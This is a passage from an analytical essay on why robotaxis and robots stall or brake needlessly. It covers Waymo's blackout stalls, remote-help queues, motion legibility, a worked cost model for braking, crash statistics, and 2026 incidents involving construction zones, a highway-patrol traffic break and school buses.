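The earlier example of misread signals shows why knowing about the outage helps. On an ordinary day, 1 in 6 of the car's "dead" readings is wrong. In a blackout where 9 signals in 10 are dead, the same car with the same error rate would be wrong in only about 1 in 90,000 of them. The check then adds almost nothing, and the car can reasonably skip it. But somebody has to remove the warning promptly when the power returns, because the share of wrong "dead" readings rises as signals recover. It reaches about 1 in 1,100 when only 1 signal in 10 is still dead.

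The change lowers *a* in the queue. If it removed three quarters of the requests, the illustrative fleet would send 10 per minute and staff could keep up easily. If it removed only 40%, the fleet would initially send 24 per minute, and a queue would still form, though more slowly. Waymo has not published how far its requests have fallen.

William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended the company's performance and argued that the cars could have avoided the jams if they had been allowed to proceed without the extra check. By the reasoning above, he is probably right about most dead signals in a blackout, but his argument is less convincing for a single signal that looks dead when there is no blackout.

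The critics were more concerned about emergencies in which help might not come at all. Philip Koopman, a computer-engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that if companies mishandled a blackout, regulators would be derelict not to demand proof that they could handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wanted federal rules for remote operations, including a backup for catastrophic failures. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports both views. Smith pointed out that if a power cut also took down wireless communications, the cars could not receive remote assistance. In the queue formula, s would be zero, and every car that asked for help would stay where it was, however many people the company had hired.

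Smith also objected to where the cars wait. An automated car that can't continue its trip should reach a stable state, which engineers call a "minimal risk condition." Smith has argued for four years that the standard defining levels of automation should set a minimum for what counts as one. In his view, a car that simply pauses in an active lane, in a way a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3, where a human must be ready to take over, and not in level 4, where the car is supposed to manage alone. The changes Waymo listed in December and January reduce the number of questions and speed up the company's reaction, but they don't limit how long a car may wait in a lane for an answer or require it to pull over first.

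### Stalls later in 2026

No later outage of the same size has tested the update, but Waymo's cars have stalled in other conditions. On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for the fireworks, and several robotaxis stopped in travel lanes. Some reportedly ran out of battery power. Tow trucks could not get through the traffic, and some removals took three to four hours, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. Gridlock seems to have been the cause, so the episode reveals little about the fix for dead signals. But it suggests that a company can't always rely on sending somebody to collect a stalled car, since the same traffic can delay the tow truck.

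Lurie then asked California to make companies prove through testing that their cars could cope with such events. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reports that a proposed federal bill would set standards to keep robotaxis from blocking first responders. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had written to developers on 8 July about cars that blocked ambulances or drove into emergency scenes, according to News Anyway's *San Francisco AV Regulations* (2026). The agency called the problem a "functional insufficiency". That term resembles the language of the international standard for car makers, which covers both incomplete specifications and poor performance, so it doesn't show which of the two was at fault.

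Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reported that Waymo paused its service in the city again in November after cars stopped on flooded streets, one of them in a crosswalk. In May, the company had recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles because one had driven into a flooded road in San Antonio. Stopping to avoid deep water is warranted, but a careful driver would try not to stop in a crosswalk. Nobody has established whether the San Francisco cars got stuck because the recall had made them more cautious around water.

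In March 2026, robotaxis stalled repeatedly at a single junction in Culver City, near Los Angeles, and the cause was not disclosed. The repetition at one place suggests a local cause, perhaps a map error or a layout that the planner handles badly, and makes a citywide surge in requests less likely. Without the cars' logs, an outsider can't tell whether they found no safe path, misread the junction or were waiting for a person to answer.

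## Why caution alone is hard for others to predict

Each machine stood still or braked for a reason its designers could defend, whether in the crowds, on the open road, at the four-way stop or in the blackout. The designers left out something different in each case.

| Case | What the design left out | Where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Robot in a crowd | People's willingness to make room | The forecast of where people will go |
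| Car braking on an open road | The driver behind | The objective |
| Car at a four-way stop | The signal for claiming a turn | The forecast and the choice of movements |
| Robotaxi at a dead traffic light | The cost of waiting in the road | The rule for requesting help |

The entry for the open road is the least certain. Other vehicles hit early driverless cars from behind unusually often, but city driving explains part of that, and the companies have not published how much weight their planning software gives to the driver behind.

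In all four cases, someone else has to guess what the machine will do next and act on that guess. A diner has to decide whether to step aside, and a driver at a junction whether to cross. A planner built only to avoid collisions is not designed to make that guess easier, and its caution can make the guess harder.

### A reason nobody else can see

When a driver brakes for a child, the driver behind can often see the child too. But a driverless car's planner may brake because a risk estimate has crossed a threshold, and other drivers can't see that estimate. Suppose the planner brakes whenever it puts the chance of hitting a pedestrian above 0.01%. If its estimate for somebody standing on the pavement rises from 0.009% to 0.011%, the car brakes even though nothing in the street has visibly changed.

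He and colleagues' persuasive car shows how abruptly a car's behavior can change. Slightly lowering its estimate of the other driver's willingness to yield was enough to stop it from ever going first against a driver who had meant to go. The driver's actual willingness had not changed, so they could not tell which version of the car they had met.

Human drivers also hesitate for private reasons, such as looking for a house number. But drivers have similar eyesight and habits, so they can usually guess what might confuse another driver. They are much less able to guess what confuses a driverless car. In the blackout, the immediate cause of a long wait at a junction was a delay in a remote worker reaching the car's request, which other drivers could not see.

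*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that people often confuse. Motion is predictable if someone who knows the robot's goal would have expected it. It is legible if someone who doesn't know the goal can work it out quickly and confidently from the motion. The two can conflict. Suppose a robot arm reaches for one of two bottles standing side by side. Most people would expect a straight reach, but the first half of that motion could lead to either bottle. Swinging the arm out to one side looks odder but reveals the target sooner.

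Their measure of legibility averages the observer's confidence in the true goal G over the course of the movement:

legibility = Σ w(t) × P(G | motion up to time t) / Σ w(t)

The weights w(t) are larger at the start, so a movement scores well if it reveals the goal early. By contrast, the most predictable path to a known goal is the most efficient one, assuming people expect a robot to be efficient.

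A driver following another car needs it to be predictable. The driver expects it to continue along the road, and a stop without visible cause breaks that expectation. Drivers facing a car across a four-way stop don't know whether it will go or yield, so they need its movement to be legible, meaning that it shows which of the two will happen. Edging forward does this. A planner that counts only travel time and collisions rewards neither property, and may penalise edging forward because it brings the car closer to other vehicles.

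In a later test, *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had people work on a task with a robot. Legible motion made the collaboration more fluent than predictable motion, and motion planned only to reach the goal and avoid collisions could harm coordination. Planners that freeze work in much the same way, although a robot working beside one attentive partner is a much easier case than a car among strangers.

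### What a standing vehicle tells other people

A car standing at a junction may be yielding, about to go, or stuck. Another driver should cross if the car is yielding and hold back if it is about to go, but may have to find a way round it if it is stuck.

Another driver learns little about what a car will do by watching it stand still. This example uses invented numbers and the same kind of probability as the legibility formula. Suppose the driver initially thinks there is a 60% chance that the car is yielding, 30% that it is about to go and 10% that it is stuck. One second of standing still is consistent with all three, so the probabilities barely change. Suppose that after ten seconds, a car that was about to go would still be there 5% of the time, a yielding car 30% of the time and a stuck car always. If the car is still there, the probabilities become 61% yielding, 5% about to go and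 34% stuck. The driver has learned that the car probably won't set off soon, but is hardly any surer that it is yielding.

Edging forward is far more informative. Suppose a car edges forward in the first second 80% of the time if it is about to go, 5% of the time if it is yielding, and 1% of the time if it is stuck. If this car edges forward, the chance that it is about to go rises from 30% to 89%.

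If the car then stops again, most of that gain disappears. Suppose a car that is going would stop again 10% of the time, a yielding one 90% of the time and a stuck one always. The driver is left with a 46% chance that the car is going and a 52% chance that it is yielding, and such nearly even odds are little help. Brown filmed false starts of this kind at American intersections.

A human driver can wave to settle who goes first. Alam and colleagues point out that eye contact, gestures and other informal cues are often missing or weaker when one of the cars is driverless. Hazard lights help a little, and some of the Waymos that stalled in the blackout had theirs on. But a car waiting for remote confirmation may set off without warning once somebody answers.

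There is less evidence than theory about how people interpret hesitant machines. Trautman and colleagues based their remark that a stopped robot is hard to understand only on observation, and Yang and colleagues tested their responsive car only in virtual reality. Some of Stratton and colleagues' participants found the robot that ignored them more predictable, so a machine can be easy to predict and still unpleasant to be near.

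If robotaxis in a city always stop too long at junctions, local drivers will come to expect it. Alam and colleagues cite research suggesting that drivers may already behave differently around cars they recognise as driverless. This learning probably helps with regular habits, like a complete stop at every stop sign. It helps less with stops triggered by an internal estimate, because a driver can learn that such stops are common without learning when the next one will come. A software update can also change the habits of a whole fleet within weeks, without notice to other drivers.

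### The risk that the stop creates

Some needless stops come from plain arithmetic with a term missing. The figures here are illustrative, as in the earlier examples. Let p be the chance that the car will hit something if it carries on. A collision costs 10,000 units and stopping costs 1 unit in delay, so the car brakes when

p × 10,000 > 1

which means whenever p is above 0.01%.

Now include the driver behind. Suppose a hard stop carries a 1% chance of an impact from the rear, and that such an impact costs 1,000 units because it is usually less severe. Stopping then costs

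1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 11

and the car should brake only when p is above 11 / 10,000, or 0.11%. The threshold is eleven times as high. For a child in the road the difference is irrelevant, because p might be 50% and the car should brake under either rule. The missing term affects doubtful cases. At p = 0.05%, braking removes 5 units of expected harm in front and adds 10 behind, before anyone counts the delay.

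The chance of a rear impact also depends on the traffic behind. The threshold for braking drops back to 0.01% when the road behind is empty and rises to 0.51% when a tailgater would hit the car 5% of the time. So a planner that accounts for the driver behind should brake for a shadow only in some traffic, and its sensors usually cover the road behind well enough to tell the difference.

The omission affects how hard the car brakes as well. Suppose gentle braking removes only half of the risk in front but cuts the chance of a rear impact to 0.1%. The expected costs are

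no braking: 10,000 × p

gentle braking: 5,000 × p + 2

hard braking: 11

Gentle braking is best when p is between 0.04% and 0.18%, and hard braking is best above that. If the planner leaves out the driver behind, both kinds of braking carry a delay penalty of 1 unit, and hard braking always scores better than gentle braking because it removes more of the risk in front. That planner would brake gently only if it also counted something like passenger comfort, even though gentle braking gives the driver behind more time and a clearer warning.

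A real objective has far more terms, and the 1% is hard to estimate because it depends on how attentive an unknown driver is. The same reasoning applies to the blackout, where the missing term was obstruction rather than a rear impact. The waiting rule apparently made no distinction between a ten-second check in a lane, which does little harm, and a forty-minute one, which may block an ambulance.

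### Perception, prediction or specification

Specification failure is one of several possible diagnoses, and poor perception is the simplest alternative. Poor perception explains part of the cars' trouble during the blackout, since they would have needed fewer checks if they had recognised dead signals more reliably. It doesn't explain the dining-hall robot's trouble, because overhead cameras gave the robot people's positions. It also doesn't fit the Google car at the four-way stop, because the other cars really were creeping forward.

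Poor prediction is a better rival explanation for freezing. A forecast that included people's reactions could have freed both the robot in the crowd and the car at the junction. Rudner and Toner, who use "specification" to mean the objective, would presumably call those failures of the model, so to that extent the dispute is about words. But poor prediction doesn't explain every case. Stratton and colleagues gave real robots cooperative forecasts and found no clear benefit. The planner by He and colleagues predicted how the other driver would respond, but its fixed limit on risk could still hold it back needlessly. Even a perfect forecast of the driver behind doesn't help a planner whose objective doesn't penalize being hit. In the blackout, predicting the traffic would not have freed a car that had to wait for a remote answer.

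The broad sense of specification failure, which includes assumptions built in by the designers, fits all four cases, partly because it was made to fit them. The narrow sense fits the blackout best, since the rule for requesting help set no limit on the wait. It would also fit the open-road case if the planner ignored the driver behind, but nobody outside the companies has established that it did.

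### Trading convenience for safety

The remaining diagnosis is that nothing failed and designers knowingly accepted some needless stops, because a car that never stops needlessly will sometimes fail to stop when it should. Companies have given direct evidence of such choices. Urmson admitted in 2015 that Google's cars were more cautious than necessary, and Waymo described its remote checks as a precaution from its early deployment.

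The crash record is the strongest evidence for this view. In the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study by Teoh and colleagues, driverless Waymos had 1.28 crashes per million miles serious enough to report to the police, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* also reports 81% fewer injury crashes. The comparison included only 64 driverless Waymo crashes of any kind, so the injury figure must be based on few cases. The institute is independent of Waymo, but it relied on the company's mileage figures.

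Waymo's own figures cover more driving. *Data* (2026), a news report on the company's record in Phoenix, gives 0.58 injury crashes per million miles up to December 2025, compared with a human benchmark of 1.98. For crashes causing serious injury or death, the rates are 0.01 and 0.10. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that Waymo claims 82% fewer injury-causing crashes and 95% fewer serious ones across all its driverless miles. The company produced both the crash rates and the benchmarks.

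If the Phoenix figures are right, Waymo's cars avoid 1.4 injury crashes per million miles. Suppose they also delay other people by one minute every 10 miles. That is about 1,700 hours of delay per million miles, or 1,200 hours for each injury crash avoided. Many cities would probably accept that tradeoff, and a company could defend it openly.

However, this calculation counts the safety of the whole car as a benefit of the needless stops. David Harkey, the institute's president, instead explained the result by noting that human drivers can be impaired, drowsy or inattentive. A driverless car would keep its advantages over such drivers even if it no longer braked for shadows. To justify the needless stops, a company would have to show that the same car without them injures more people. Waymo has been making its cars more assertive, which might have tested this, but the Phoenix rates combine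 years of driving, so a recent change would barely affect them.

Results also differ between cities. ConsumerAffairs reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 35% below in San Francisco, and 4% above in Austin, where the sample was small. The smaller advantage in San Francisco could have many causes, and nobody has linked it to hesitation. But it means that a Phoenix figure is a poor guide to what caution achieves on crowded streets.

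"Convenience" also understates some of what other people lose. In the opinion piece *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, Tsipursky (2026) notes that crash statistics leave out cars that block bike lanes or emergency responders. The ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late in the blackout would not appear in any of the rates above. Rear impacts can also be fatal. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after being hit by an oncoming car. The account in *Data* leaves open whether the Waymo had braked, so the death is not evidence of overcaution.

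Some stops give up convenience without improving safety. In the example with the driver behind, braking at p = 0.05% is less convenient and also increases the expected harm from crashes, so a designer who had weighed all the effects would not choose it. The blackout checks are closer to a real trade of convenience for safety, since Waymo chose them knowingly and they worked in smaller outages. But Waymo seems not to have accounted for hundreds of cars needing the same check at once, and it changed the software within weeks.

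### Cars that should have waited

In several incidents in 2026, Waymo's cars went ahead where almost any driver would have waited. These incidents suggest that overcaution is only part of the problem, and that making the cars less cautious probably wouldn't be enough to fix it.

On 6 November, California Highway Patrol officers were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco while others cleared debris. In such a traffic break, or rolling roadblock, one or more patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes, and drivers stay behind them (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). A Waymo tried to get past. According to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), the patrol said several officers had to block the car with their cruisers before it stayed back. Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the Waymo.

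The day before, three Waymos had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department found "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. It cited the traffic break too, but based that finding on repeated entries into construction zones. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the department had dealt with similar incidents on 18 May. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions, and it also suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

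The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where people direct traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) reports that 4,488 vehicles were affected and describes eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. Waymo was still working on a remedy for the closed lanes. It is unclear whether the eleven incidents include the traffic break, which did not involve a junction or, strictly, a closed lane.

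The recall for hand-directed junctions followed a crash on 8 May. According to AutoSpies, an officer signalled the Waymo to stop, and it stopped. Cross-traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times confirms the outline and adds that Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November. A human driver who loses sight of an officer for a moment knows that the instruction to stop still applies. Better sensors couldn't have seen through the traffic, so the software seems to have lacked a norm for how long an instruction lasts.

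The traffic break fits the same diagnosis, though Waymo has not published the cause. A planner that treats patrol cars only as slow vehicles to avoid will try to pass them if it finds an open lane beside them. Suppose it estimates a 0.001% chance of a collision from passing, and its penalties are 1 for waiting and 10,000 for a collision. The expected penalty for passing is then 0.1, so the planner passes. To prevent this by raising the collision penalty, its designers would have to set it above 100,000. On ordinary roads, ignoring the driver behind, the same car would then brake at any risk above 0.001% instead of 0.01%, and it would freeze far more often. Lowering the penalty to reduce freezing would make the planner favour passing the patrol cars even more. No single penalty gives the right behaviour in both places, but a norm that drivers stay behind a rolling roadblock would.

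Closed lanes are harder to classify. Waymo had already recalled 3,871 vehicles for driving into freeway construction zones. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs that they had not recognised, and on 18 May, seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the cars may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Failing to recognise the zone would be a perception error, but the first cause would mean that caution about one hazard steered the cars into another. The remedy addressed both causes by improving recognition of construction zones, giving them more priority and slowing the car when it might be in one. According to the California department, the November incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective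 action, so either the remedy was incomplete or these cars entered the lanes for a new reason.

### A norm against blocking the way

Adding norms one at a time can also go wrong. Waymo had designed its cars not to impede buses and other priority vehicles, a sensible answer to the complaint that robotaxis block the road. In the autumn of 2025, some of its cars stopped correctly for school buses with flashing red lights and then drove on too early. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that while a car was yielding to the bus, its software sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and moved it off "in order to cease impeding the other vehicle".

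The feature had not caused this problem until a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what others intended to do. Prediction and specification both contributed. The new forecasts wrongly showed the car blocking somebody, and the rules allowed that to outweigh the duty to stay put. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. After its fix, moving out of the way no longer took priority over staying stopped for the bus.

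The fix may not have been enough. The Straits Times reports that federal regulators opened a new inquiry in November 2026, and that most of the violations they are examining happened after the company said it had deployed the fix. The inquiry doesn't establish that the fix failed, and the later violations may have other causes.

Regulators must next ask how a company can show that its cars will follow norms like these. Before lifting the freeway ban, California wants evidence that Waymo's cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Tsipursky suggests that federal standards should require manufacturers to identify when ordinary rules may conflict with directions from people on the scene, and to demonstrate what their cars will do, including when the software's confidence drops. Both approaches suit situations that someone can list in advance.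 A needless stop on an open road would be harder to test for, because no officer, cone or school bus marks where it will happen.
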